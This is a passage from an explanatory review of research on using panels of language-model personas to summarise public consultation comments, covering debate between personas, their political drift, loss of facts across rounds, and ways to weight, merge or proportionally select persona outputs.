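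Even the best method left out more than half the points. This may be partly because the published examples are single sentences, and a consultation summary could be longer. A panel of nine personas would have to beat the best of nine summaries from one prompt.

### A persona with no politics

*When Bigger Isn't Better* tests the fair-summariser persona. Its 13 open models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, summarised 181 news events. Each event had three to nine articles, with at least one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. Two of its five fairness measures are versions of the gap between sides and the distance from the input's proportions. The other three are the share of sentences with a neutral tone, the share of named entities (such as people and organisations) that the summary kept, and how closely the summary's sentiment towards the main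 entities matched that of the articles.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with four prompts intended to reduce bias. One told the model to separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives, and another gave it step-by-step guidelines. A third supplied each publisher's name and political leaning and asked for proportional coverage. The fourth, a persona prompt, differed very little from the plain prompt. Both called the model a summarisation assistant, but the persona prompt also described it as unbiased and said it "presents information without favouring any particular viewpoint".

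The persona generally brought the political mix of the summaries closer to that of the articles. Most models also used more neutral sentences when given any of the four prompts, but the prompts had mixed effects on the gap between sides. Results varied by model family, and the study shows these differences in charts without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how much the persona helped each family.

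Some of the drawbacks were common to all three families. The researchers compared the prompts on a medium-sized model from each family (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). With the plain prompt, these models kept only 8 to 10 per cent of the entities in the articles, and the debiasing prompts reduced that share further. The persona also lowered each model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with its sources, by about 0.014 from a baseline of 0.36 to 0.38. More paraphrasing could explain this small drop. The loss of entities would matter more in a consultation, because a neutral summary could omit the one disability group that objected.

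Sentiment towards named people barely changed under any of the prompts. The researchers suspect that models encode this sentiment deep in their internal representations, where a prompt that mostly affects surface wording can't reach it, but they did not test this. The measure may also be part of the problem. It compares the shares of positive, neutral and negative sentences about a person in the articles with those in the summary. One summary in the study has only three sentences about Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Changing the tone of one sentence would shift the result by a third, so the scores could stay poor even if a prompt improved the wording.

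Choosing among several summaries didn't solve the problem either. The largest model in each family compared all the family's summaries and picked the one it judged fairest. This narrowed the gap between political sides for Llama, changed little for Qwen, and made most of the measures worse for Gemma. Reranking worked better for Ri and colleagues, perhaps because their judge rated only coverage and validity, while the judge in the news study had to weigh five kinds of fairness at once.

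The step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent improvement, but they would be risky in a consultation. They include an instruction to note alternative views if these are "implied or inferable from the text", and a model following it could add an objection that no resident made.

The study included no left-wing or right-wing summariser, so its results cannot show whether a panel of partisan personas would be fairer than a single neutral one.

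### Reading everyone's comments as a partisan

A partisan-reader summary covers all the comments, but the persona affects what seems important. To see what might go wrong, suppose a conservative reader and a progressive reader each summarise the 100 comments on the town-centre plan in 60 words. The word counts below are invented.

| Reason | Comments | Conservative reader | Progressive reader | Both together |
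|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 35 | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words |
| Safety | 15 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only with more parking | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss of trade | 25 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Disabled access | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Personal liberty | 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Both summaries give 30 words to supporters and 30 to opponents, so both would pass a check for balance. But the conservative reader left out disabled access, which makes the opposition appear to be only about money and freedom. The progressive reader left out the parking condition, which makes ten conditional supporters look like firm ones.

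Together, the two summaries include all six reasons, but they don't reflect how many comments gave each one, because the five comments about liberty get as much space as the 35 about air quality. Combining summaries also improves coverage only if the readers omit different things.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* gives some reason to include a conservative persona on the panel. In that study, summaries toned down the praise in 41 per cent of 835 pro-Republican articles, but the criticism in only 23 per cent of 4,203 anti-Republican ones. A conservative persona might preserve more of the praise, but it might also exaggerate it, and the study did not test personas.

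The closest test of summaries for partisan readers uses news articles. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 articles on abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and PaLM 2) wrote a default, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from the partisan ones. If two sets of summaries were indistinguishable, a classifier would be right about half the time. On average, the classifiers distinguished default summaries from pro-Democratic ones with 55 per cent accuracy and from pro-Republican ones with 58 per cent. The default summaries were therefore slightly closer to the Democratic versions. The difference in accuracy was 4.9 percentage points for LLaMA but almost zero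 for Vicuna, and the largest single difference was 9.5 points, for PaLM 2 on gun control.

Accuracy this close to chance suggests that the political instruction often changed the summaries very little, although a better classifier might have found more differences. The changes it did make followed familiar party lines. On immigration, the pro-Democratic summaries used words such as "comprehensive" and "reform" more often, and the pro-Republican ones used "security" and "fence". Vijay and colleagues also compared each model's 20 most distinctive words for each party, and found that pairs of different models shared an average of 41 per cent of the Democratic words and 37 per cent of the Republican ones. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 55 and 52 per cent, because they include each model's perfect match with itself.) A panel that uses several models may therefore still repeat stock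 phrases.

For public input, the main gap in this study is that it did not compare the summaries with the articles. If a pro-Republican summary mentions border security, the model may have selected a point from the article, which affects proportion, or added one that it associates with Republicans, which affects validity. In three of the four models, both kinds of partisan summary were longer on average than the default ones, which is consistent with added material but doesn't prove it. Each summary also covered a single article, so the models never had to choose which contributors to leave out.

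A literature search found no direct test of partisan readers summarising a pool of public comments. Research on other kinds of reader suggests that a persona alone may be a poor guide to which content to select. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) tailored meeting summaries to particular participants. Adding only a description of the reader to the prompt produced less suitable summaries than having the model first answer questions from the reader's point of view and then use the answers to select facts. The questions also made the model less likely to invent details about the reader, which had distorted its choice of content, and a prompt that gives only the word "conservative" leaves even more to invent.

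A proper test on public comments would have the same models summarise the same comments with and without partisan personas, then check every point in the summaries against the comments. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) makes a similar comparison for research papers. Two models each write one summary with a profile of the reader and one without, and the reader ranks the summaries. Such rankings would be a poor measure for a public consultation, because a councillor who favours a proposal may prefer a summary that leaves out the objections.

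## Having the personas argue with one another

The conservative and progressive readers in the town-centre example each left out a reason that the other included. If each saw the other's draft before the merge, both could repair the omission. In this variant, persona debate, the personas state a case, read one another's and revise:

1. Each persona writes its own text without seeing the others.
2. The operator gives every persona all the texts from the previous round and asks it to revise its own.
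3. The personas repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The merge works from the texts of the last round.

A panel of k personas with R rounds of revision takes k × (R + 1) model calls before the merge, so five personas and two rounds need 15.

The extra calls are meant to let personas with opposed standpoints expose one another's omissions. For example, a persona that opposes the town-centre closure may point out that a supporter's draft ignores the traders. But exchanging drafts only passes on what a persona has already written. If both personas overlook the five comments about liberty, the model can recover them only by rereading the original comments, which the operator must supply again in step 2. The exchange can also spread invented points. If the opponent adds its invented objection about ambulances, the supporter may answer it, and the objection then appears in both drafts.

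Debate can also lead the personas to change their political views, which a summary doesn't require. The conservative reader should add the missing comments on disabled access, but it doesn't need to become less conservative to do so.

### Evidence from stereotype tests

The most favourable results concern social stereotypes. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) give each question to three personas: two from contrasting groups, such as a grandfather and a grandson, and a neutral member of the general public. Each persona answers with reasons, then reads all three answers and revises its own, for three rounds. The model then drops the personas, reads the final answers and chooses one.

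Their main test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about 11 kinds of stereotype. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined. Half the questions include extra information that makes the answer clear, for instance that the grandson was struggling with the app.

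The bias score is defined differently for each half. Where the information is missing, it is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that reverse the stereotype. Where the information is present, it is the model's accuracy when the truth fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the truth contradicts it. In both halves, zero means no lean either way. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the bias score averaged over the two halves.

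| Method | Accuracy, information missing | Accuracy, information present | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60% | 90% | 0.074 |
| Plain prompt, majority of several answers | 63% | 92% | 0.076 |
| One prompt asking for both groups' perspectives | 54% | 86% | 0.083 |
| Debate without assigned identities | 83% | 83% | 0.076 |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 91% | 88% | 0.058 |

Asking for both perspectives in a single prompt made the results worse, so the separate calls and the exchange seem to help. Most of the improvement came after one round of revision, and accuracy hardly changed after the second. Chen and colleagues also compared the debate with a majority vote over 15 answers to the plain prompt. The vote takes more computation, but the debate did better overall.

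But the gain comes entirely from questions with missing information. When the information was present, the debate was slightly less accurate than the plain prompt and had a higher bias score, at 0.088 against 0.071. That half of the test is closer to a consultation, because the comments contain the evidence and the summariser has to report it. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the debate left accuracy on those questions at 87 per cent and reduced the bias score from 0.021 to 0.007, although a majority vote over plain answers reached 91 per cent accuracy.

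On StereoSet, a second stereotype test, the debate raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 24 to 61 per cent and cut its bias score from 0.165 to 0.051. In the version Chen and colleagues used, "unknown" is always the correct answer. A debate that only made the model more cautious would therefore score well, but caution is of little use to a council that wants to know what 100 residents wrote.

Without the neutral persona, Llama 3.1 8B did barely better on BBQ than with the plain prompt, with 78 per cent accuracy and a bias score of 0.075. Adding the neutral persona raised accuracy to 89 per cent and lowered the bias score to 0.056. Chen and colleagues think it stops either side from dominating, though it may just be the persona most likely to answer that nobody can tell. Either way, the result is evidence against using a panel with only a left and a right persona.

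All these tests use multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Chen and colleagues expect the idea to work for open-ended writing too, but they note that there is no agreed, unbiased standard for scoring such writing.

### Partisans who drift

Political debates between personas have a known weakness, which *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) described in models that are now old. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, and added a default persona with the single instruction "You are an American". The personas debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after each round, they rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The ratings stayed out of the transcript so they could not influence the discussion.

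The default persona held its position while the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On three topics the default persona sided with the Democrats, so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it took no clear side, and the partisans moved towards a middle position. The drift also occurred without the default persona, even when two Republicans debated each other, whereas like-minded groups of real voters in an English experiment became more polarised.

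In a further test, Taubenfeld and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, then repeated the debates with the original life stories. The personas now drifted towards the Republican position, which suggests that the drift comes from the model rather than from better arguments on one side.

Debate can therefore undo the balance that the persona prompts created. Suppose an operator has centred a pair of personas on zero, at −7 and +7, and the model's own position is −3. If debate halves the distance between each persona and the model's own position, the left persona ends at −5 and the right one at +2. The personas are now closer together, and their midpoint has moved from zero to −1.5.

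In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tested a more formal debate with five models, including Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral persona made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then made closing statements. The partisans tried to win over the neutral persona, which was instructed to listen to both. The researchers had another model, Mistral 7B, score each statement from 1 to 7 instead of asking the personas to rate themselves.

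The Republicans again tended to move towards the other two, while the Democrats and the neutral persona stayed roughly where they started, with the neutral persona closer to the Democrats. In the basic debate on gun violence, however, the Llama Republican first softened and later became more opposed to gun control than before. Bandaru and colleagues also found that some groups reinforced their members' views, such as two Democrats and a neutral persona debating abortion. These exceptions are hard to interpret because there were only ten runs per topic and the judge was a small model, but they show that personas do not always drift towards the centre.

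In the stereotype tests, a debate between two opposed personas needed a neutral third to work well. But in political debates, a persona described only as an American brings in the lean that the panel is supposed to remove. A more explicitly centrist persona may only express the same lean more mildly, as happened with Gemma 3 27B.

The order of speaking also significantly changed the average scores on three of the four topics, and all three personas leaned further right early in the debate if the Republican spoke first. This effect had largely gone by the closing statements. Announcing that a statement would be the last moved the Republicans towards the Democrats on most topics. In a summarising panel, the operator can avoid a speaking order by having all the personas write at the same time, as the loop above does.

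### The persona's label can decide the argument

A persona may win an argument because of who it is supposed to be. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, wrote the opening arguments in advance so they could swap the personas' labels without changing the opening text. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 on 455 science questions and 854 debatable claims.

When personas argued with a model that had no persona, the model gave way more often to some labels than to others, with an average gap of 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted personas. For example, GPT-4o gave way to white personas 66 per cent of the time and to personas of other races at least 76 per cent of the time. Personas also gave way more often to others with the same label. When Gemini 1.5 Pro debated claims as personas with assigned races, they gave way on average 46 per cent of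 the time to personas of the same race, compared with 34 per cent across all pairs.

Li and colleagues tested labels for gender and race, not party, so the size and direction of any effect between a Conservative and a Labour persona are unknown. In their experiments, each persona knew the identity of the others. An operator who wants drafts to be judged on their content could therefore remove the labels before sharing them, although a draft's style may still reveal which persona wrote it.

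### Facts that disappear between rounds

For a summary, losing content matters more than changing position. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, traced individual facts through three rounds of discussion. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each background text into short facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change how a reader judged the issue. Each participant received an initial answer and some of the facts, and the group together held all the facts. After each round, a model checked which facts still appeared in what the participants wrote.

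Before the discussion, the participants' texts contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds, between 22 and 72 per cent of those facts no longer appeared in any text, depending on the model, the material and who could read whose messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most, while Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 lost much less. Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 68 per cent of critical facts when all participants read one another's texts, but 19 per cent when they rewrote three times without contact.

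Wan and colleagues also report that individual participants kept an even smaller share of their own facts, but that measure is harder to interpret. It divides the number of facts a participant kept by the number it started with or mentioned later. A participant that starts with three facts, keeps them all and adopts three from others therefore scores only 50 per cent. A debate between summarisers is meant to get them to adopt each other's facts, so the count for the whole group is the fairer test.

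The lost facts tended to be more specific than the surviving ones. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad statements), the lost facts averaged 2.33 and the surviving ones 2.73. In the town-centre case, "residents raised concerns about access" might well survive while disabled people's need to be driven to the market disappears. GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the issue in 58 per cent of the news stories, up from 34 per cent after one round.

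The participants' answers also converged, and the majority's final answer matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59 to 76 per cent of cases. Instructing the participants to be stubborn kept their answers apart but hardly changed how many facts remained. A persona can therefore keep its political position throughout a debate while dropping the evidence for it.

In these tests, choosing a model that retains detail mattered more than mixing models. A mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of the critical facts from the news stories after three rounds, compared with 36 per cent for a group of three GPT versions. But groups using only Gemini 3 kept 62 to 65 per cent, and groups using only Qwen 3.5 kept 70 to 72 per cent.

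Debate was also poor at removing falsehoods. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 participant a false claim about a news story and told it to argue the opposite side. The claim appeared in 59 per cent of the final texts, and when it was picked up early, it was gone by the end in only 13 per cent of cases. The other participants each had only part of the story. When GPT-4.1 had the full article, it recognised every false claim. This suggests giving every persona all the comments, so that it can check another persona's objection about ambulances against what residents wrote.

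Facts missing from the last round are still in the comments or first drafts, which the operator can include in the merge along with the revised texts. The personas could also list one another's omissions and cite the relevant comments, instead of rewriting a whole summary each time. Wan and colleagues suggest something similar for future systems, a shared ledger of evidence, but have not tested it.

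### Five personas from a citizens' assembly

The personas may have drifted towards a common position only because they were too vague or too alike. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) addresses this possibility with a pilot that builds personas from the answers of real assembly members. The pilot compares the simulated groups with human assemblies on the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to measure whether a group's reasons and conclusions fit together.

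Participants first rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the topic, and rank a smaller number of policy options. They do this again after deliberating. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, each on a scale from −1 to +1. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average, over all pairs, of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|

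Suppose two residents' ratings of the reasons for and against the town-centre closure correlate at 0.6, but their rankings of the options correlate at only 0.2. The difference is 0.4, so their index is 0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, the difference falls to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. The index can be high even when residents disagree. Two residents with correlations of −0.5 on both measures would score a perfect 1, because they disagree about the options as much as about the reasons.

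Flechtner also measures diversity as the average distance between participants' full sets of answers. In human assemblies on 12 topics, this distance started at about 18.8 and fell by 1.2 as participants deliberated. In groups of five models without personas, drawn from families such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, it started at about 6.5 and rose very slightly. Detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised the model groups' index by only about 0.03, compared with a rise of 0.099 in the human assemblies.

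The pilot covered Australia's energy future, a bridge in Fremantle and Swiss healthcare. For each topic, software sorted the human participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A model then turned the five ratings that most distinguished each cluster into a description of at least 140 words, covering its values and the policies it would support. If a second model couldn't recover at least three of the five ratings from the description, the first model tried again. The five personas then formed a group to deliberate, and two models ran 60 deliberations in all.

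| Measure | Groups with personas | Human assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity at the start | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in the index | −0.058 (not significant) | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on policy options | −0.008 (not significant) | +0.104 |

The personas raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Flechtner also reports the −0.058 as a regression coefficient, which would make it the difference from groups without personas rather than the change during deliberation, but either way there is no sign of a benefit.

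The personas also updated their views differently from the human participants, who came to agree more on both considerations and policy options, with a somewhat larger change on the options. The personas came to agree more on the considerations, but their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before. Flechtner infers that the models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, the reverse of what should happen in deliberation.

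The prompts offer a simpler explanation. Flechtner left policy rankings out of the clustering so that each persona would work out its preferences from its values. But the instructions for writing the personas required a description of the policies each viewpoint would support or oppose, and the Swiss example firmly backs income-based health contributions. The deliberation prompt then instructed the model to adopt the viewpoint consistently in the survey and the discussion. A model that follows these instructions will keep its policy ranking whatever the others say.

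The 60 deliberations covered only six combinations of topic and model, and every group on a topic used the same five personas, so the effective sample is also smaller than 60. The result for agreement on considerations was only moderately strong (p = 0.039), and the human figure for the index comes from all 12 assemblies, not the three in the pilot. Flechtner describes the pilot as diagnostic, not confirmatory.

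### Do cluster profiles push the personas too far apart?

The personas' starting diversity was nearly 50% higher than that of real assemblies, which is suspicious because the personas came from real participants. The comparison is uneven, since the human figure is an average over 12 topics and this kind of distance grows with the number of questions. The way the pilot represents people could also inflate the personas' diversity.

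One likely cause is that each cluster got one seat, whatever its size. On energy, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 of the 29 participants, so three of the five personas came from five people and the other two came from the remaining 24. About a third of all possible pairs in the human group belonged to the same cluster, and so had fairly similar views, but no pair in the simulated group did. The Fremantle clusters were much more even, with 7 to 10 people each, but one of the Swiss clusters also contained only one person.

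The wording probably adds to the distance. The pilot's prompt used "very high" or "very low" for each of a cluster's five distinctive ratings, however small the difference from the average. One Swiss cluster of 11 people rated a statement about help with insurance premiums 0.64 standard deviations above the group's mean, which became "very high" in the prompt. On energy, ten people who were 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more favourable to nuclear power than average became a persona for whom it is "the only viable path" to cutting emissions fast enough. The second model's check may have encouraged this, because a rating is easier to recover from an emphatic description than from a lukewarm one.

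Averaging within a cluster should have the opposite effect. It removes individual quirks, so the centres of two clusters are usually closer together than two typical members, one from each. That makes the figure of 27.7 look even more like exaggeration, although the published results don't separate the effect of wording from that of seating.

If the personas started from exaggerated positions, the pilot is a weaker test of debate than its human source suggests. Real participants with moderate views and mixed loyalties might have more room to adjust their preferences than five people with emphatic positions. To find out, a researcher could first have each persona complete the survey and compare its answers with those of the people in its cluster. The researcher could then fill the seats in proportion to cluster size. On energy, proportional seating would give the two large clusters at least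 four of the five seats, and the participant who formed a cluster alone would usually have none.

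## Merging the persona outputs into one text

An operator can weight a panel before it writes, by giving larger groups more seats, or afterwards, when merging the outputs. The simplest merges weight the outputs equally or by each standpoint's share of the contributors. Others use a further model call, the moderator, to write a synthesis, or select a short list of statements in proportion to the size of each group.

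### Pooling and weighting

Pooling is simplest when the outputs are lists of points. Suppose a supporter persona in the town-centre consultation lists air quality, safety, trade and disabled access, and an opponent persona lists trade, disabled access, liberty and delays to ambulances. Without duplicates, the pool has six points. Five of them are among the residents' six reasons, so coverage is 5 of 6. Validity is also 5 of 6, because no resident mentioned ambulances.

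Pooling the personas' lists always covers at least as much as the best single list, but it also keeps every invented point. Keeping only the points that both personas list would remove the invented point about ambulances and bring validity to 2 of 2, but coverage would fall to 2 of 6 because only trade and disabled access would remain. Agreement between personas is also a poor guide to how common a view is, since both lists can include trade whether 25 residents raised it or only one did.

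The operator can weight prose by giving each side a share of the words proportional to its number of comments. The balance within each side still depends on the persona. For example, if the supporter persona leaves out the condition about parking, giving it more words won't restore that condition.

### When opposite errors cancel

A simple model shows which errors weighting can remove. Place every text on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Group k has a real average position μ_k and makes up a share π_k of the contributors. The persona for that group produces a text at

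m_k = μ_k + b + d_k

where b is the shared bias and d_k is the persona's own distortion. The merge gives this text a weight w_k, and the weights add up to one. The merged text sits at Σ w_k m_k, while a faithful summary would sit at Σ π_k μ_k. Subtracting the second from the first gives

error = Σ (w_k − π_k) μ_k + b + Σ w_k d_k

The first term comes from weights that differ from the real shares. The second is the shared bias, which the merge leaves unchanged whatever the weights. The third is the weighted sum of the personas' distortions, and a left-wing exaggeration can cancel a right-wing one only in this term.

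Suppose the left group makes up 40 per cent of contributors and averages −0.5, while the right group makes up 60 per cent and averages +0.5. A faithful summary sits at +0.1. Suppose also that both personas share a bias of −0.1, and that exaggeration shifts the left persona's text by −0.3 and the right persona's by +0.2. Their texts then sit at −0.9 and +0.6.

| Source of error | Equal weights | Proportional weights |
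|---|---|---|
| Weights that differ from the shares | −0.10 | 0 |
| Shared bias | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| The personas' own distortions | −0.05 | 0 |
| Total | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Proportional weights always remove the first error, but they remove the third in this example only because 0.4 × 0.3 happens to equal 0.6 × 0.2. If the left had 60 per cent of the contributors instead, the same two distortions would add −0.10 under proportional weights. Any slant in the moderator also adds to the total, so a slant of −0.05 would bring the totals in the table to −0.30 and −0.15.

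A plain summary with only the shared bias would also have an error of −0.10, so in this example the proportional panel does no better than a plain summary, and the equal-weight panel does worse. A panel helps if the plain summary has a further error that the personas avoid or that cancels out when their outputs are merged.

The operator could eliminate the error by giving the left persona a weight of one third. To find that weight, the operator would have to know the bias and both distortions, which amounts to already knowing the right answer. The merged text would still be misleading, because its two sides are 1.5 points apart while the real groups are only 1.0 apart.

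This illustration makes generous assumptions. It puts all opinion on one line, takes the shares as known and tracks only positions. A summary can have the right average position and still omit a group. In the town-centre case, if firm supporters are at +1, opponents at −1 and the ten people who want parking at 0, the average of all 100 is +0.10. A panel that represents only the 50 firm supporters and the 40 opponents, in proportion, averages +0.11. The error is only about 0.01, even though the panel omits the ten people who want parking.

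### A moderator that writes the synthesis

Texts can't be averaged like numbers, so many systems ask a model to combine them. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library with three kinds of component for doing this.

Agents are language models, each with a task, an optional persona and instructions for using other agents' responses. The operator can write the persona or have the library build one from the demographics and political views of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a US survey. The library picks respondents at random, using the survey's weights.

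Structures control which agents see which responses. In an ensemble, the agents work in parallel and don't see one another's responses. In a chain, each agent builds on earlier responses, and in a debate, two agents take turns. A graph lets the operator specify each connection individually.

Moderators take no part in the discussion but summarise it at the end. The operator can write a moderator's instructions, choose a template or have the moderator write its own based on the task.

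Plurals therefore offers two ways to give a group more influence. The first is to draw agents in proportion to the population, so that a group with 30 per cent of the population fills about six of 20 places. The second is to change the connections in a graph. In one of the library's examples, several agents criticise a company email about a workplace incident. The human resources manager, the public relations officer and the new employee receive the critique by an agent based on a female survey respondent before they write their own. This should increase that agent's influence, but by an unknown amount, because a connection has no numerical weight to compare with a group's share.

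The moderator's instructions can also undo careful sampling. In another example, 20 nationally representative agents suggest ways to encourage recycling, and the moderator selects the most novel ideas. That suits a brainstorm, but in a consultation it would favour unusual comments over common ones. The main experiments with Plurals measured the output's appeal rather than its fidelity. People preferred the output of simulated focus groups to that of a single prompt in 75 per cent of trials.

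In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on what a moderator does to its material. They trained six small "community models" instead of giving one model several personas. Each is a copy of Mistral 7B with further training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news outlets or Reddit. The community models comment on a question, and a larger main model combines their comments. Because the community models learned from different texts, they may share fewer errors than personas of a single model, although all six started from the same base model.

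For the paper's two main models, the combined responses covered 28 and 50 per cent more of the values on a reference list than the best alternative method did. Feng and colleagues then checked how much of the comments the final response retained. They used a model that tests whether one text logically implies another, and counted a comment as covered if it implied at least one sentence of the final response.

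On average, the final responses covered only 51 per cent of the comments. They covered 58 per cent of those from the Reddit-based models and 45 per cent of those from the news-based ones. The main model also added content of its own, as 34 per cent of the sentences in the final responses did not follow from any comment. There was no significant difference between left, centre and right, so a check for political balance would have missed both problems.

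These figures may overstate the problem for consultations. The main model was prompted to "comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages", which encourages additions, and a stricter instruction to summarise would probably produce fewer. The main models were also from 2024 or earlier. However, a long comment counted as covered even if only one of its points survived. An operator could check a merged summary in the same way against both the residents' comments and the persona outputs, and delete any sentence that neither supports.

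Modular pluralism also has a mode that produces probabilities instead of prose. The main model answers a multiple-choice question once for each community comment, and the system takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. The weights can be population shares, such as those of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. If the probabilities of supporting a closure are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the result is 0.56. The weighting is exact, but a council can't use the result to learn why people object.

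### Selecting statements instead of blending them

A synthesis of opposed views can amount to little more than a statement that opinions differ. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, avoid this by producing separate statements, each meant to express the whole viewpoint of one part of the population. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and treat the statements as candidates for a small committee.

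Their standard, balanced justified representation, works as follows for 100 participants and five statements. Each statement represents 20 participants. The set fails if at least 20 people could name another statement that all of them would rate at or above some level, such as "excellent", while all of them rate their own assigned statement below that level. The method for meeting this standard has three steps:

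1. A language model writes a statement that some group of 20 participants should rate highly.
2. The model predicts every participant's rating of the statement. The 20 with the highest predicted ratings are now represented and leave the pool.
3. The process repeats with the remaining participants until there are five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result meets the standard, even against statements nobody has written yet, if the model generates and predicts perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It also had trouble finding groups of like-minded people, so the researchers used clustering software instead.

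The researchers tested the method on abortion policy. One hundred US residents described their views at length, and the system produced five statements: three in favour of legal abortion, one against, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but support for it in cases of hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

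A much simpler method came close. When GPT-4o was given all the responses and asked for five statements, 78 people gave its statements one of the top two ratings. The researchers also tested both sets against the standard by looking for groups who would prefer a statement from the other set. The largest such group had five people when they tested their own set and nine when they tested the simpler method's, both below the 20 needed for a violation. With 100 raters and one topic, this is modest evidence that the elaborate method represents people better. Its clearer advantage is that participants can check the result. Fish and colleagues suggest letting them vote on the statements alongside those that other participants wrote, and rejecting the set if the votes reveal a violation.

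*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget. Every participant controls an equal share of the words, and a statement needs enough supporters for their combined shares to cover its length. With 100 commenters and a 60-word summary, a ten-word reason needs 17 supporters. On the town-centre plan, only air quality and trade could reach that number without support from people who gave other reasons. With a 200-word summary, five supporters are enough, so even liberty can be included.

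The method's guarantee allows for errors by the model and weakens gradually as they grow, which is more realistic than assuming perfect answers. In tests on drug reviews and one online deliberation about city improvements, the method did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality.

### Simulated individuals and a fixed budget

Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) combines simulated people with proportional selection. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) propose it in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* for questions about what people should do or think. The model chooses a suitable population, which the user may be able to change, and queries simulations of individuals from it. It then combines their answers and discloses whom it consulted and how representative the result is. Such disclosure would be useful in any persona panel, because readers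 of the merged text otherwise can't tell which standpoints went into it.

Simulating a whole population for every question would be slow and expensive. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a few individuals whose answers represent the rest. If k people are chosen from n, any n/k people have a claim to one of the k places, twice as many have a claim to two, and so on.

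The proportionality condition applies to any group large enough for two places in the selection. If every member would give an unselected response at least a certain score, then at least two of the selected responses must each get that score or higher from someone in the group. For example, if 40 of 100 people would all give an unselected response at least 7 out of 10, then at least two of the five selected responses must each get 7 or more from someone among the 40. This is a fairly weak guarantee for individuals, because a response can count towards the group's two places even if only one member rates it that highly.

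A budget rule produces a selection that meets the condition:

1. Everyone starts with a budget of 1, and each place costs n/k.
2. The rule begins with the highest possible rating as the threshold and gradually lowers it. People approve every response that they rate at or above the threshold.
3. As soon as the people who approve a response have n/k left between them, the response gets a place and they pay for it.
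4. The threshold continues to fall until all k places are full.

Suppose the 100 town-centre commenters have one vote each and choose five responses, each of which uses up 20 votes. Assume they value their own reason most, then the other reasons on their side, and the other side's reasons least. The 35 people concerned about air quality can choose one response and have 15 votes left. The 25 who wrote about trade can choose another and have 5 left. No other group has enough votes to choose a response alone.

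As the threshold falls, people begin to approve other responses from their own side. The supporters have 40 left between them, enough for two more places, and the opponents have 20, enough for one. Supporters end up with three places and opponents with two, exactly in proportion to their numbers.

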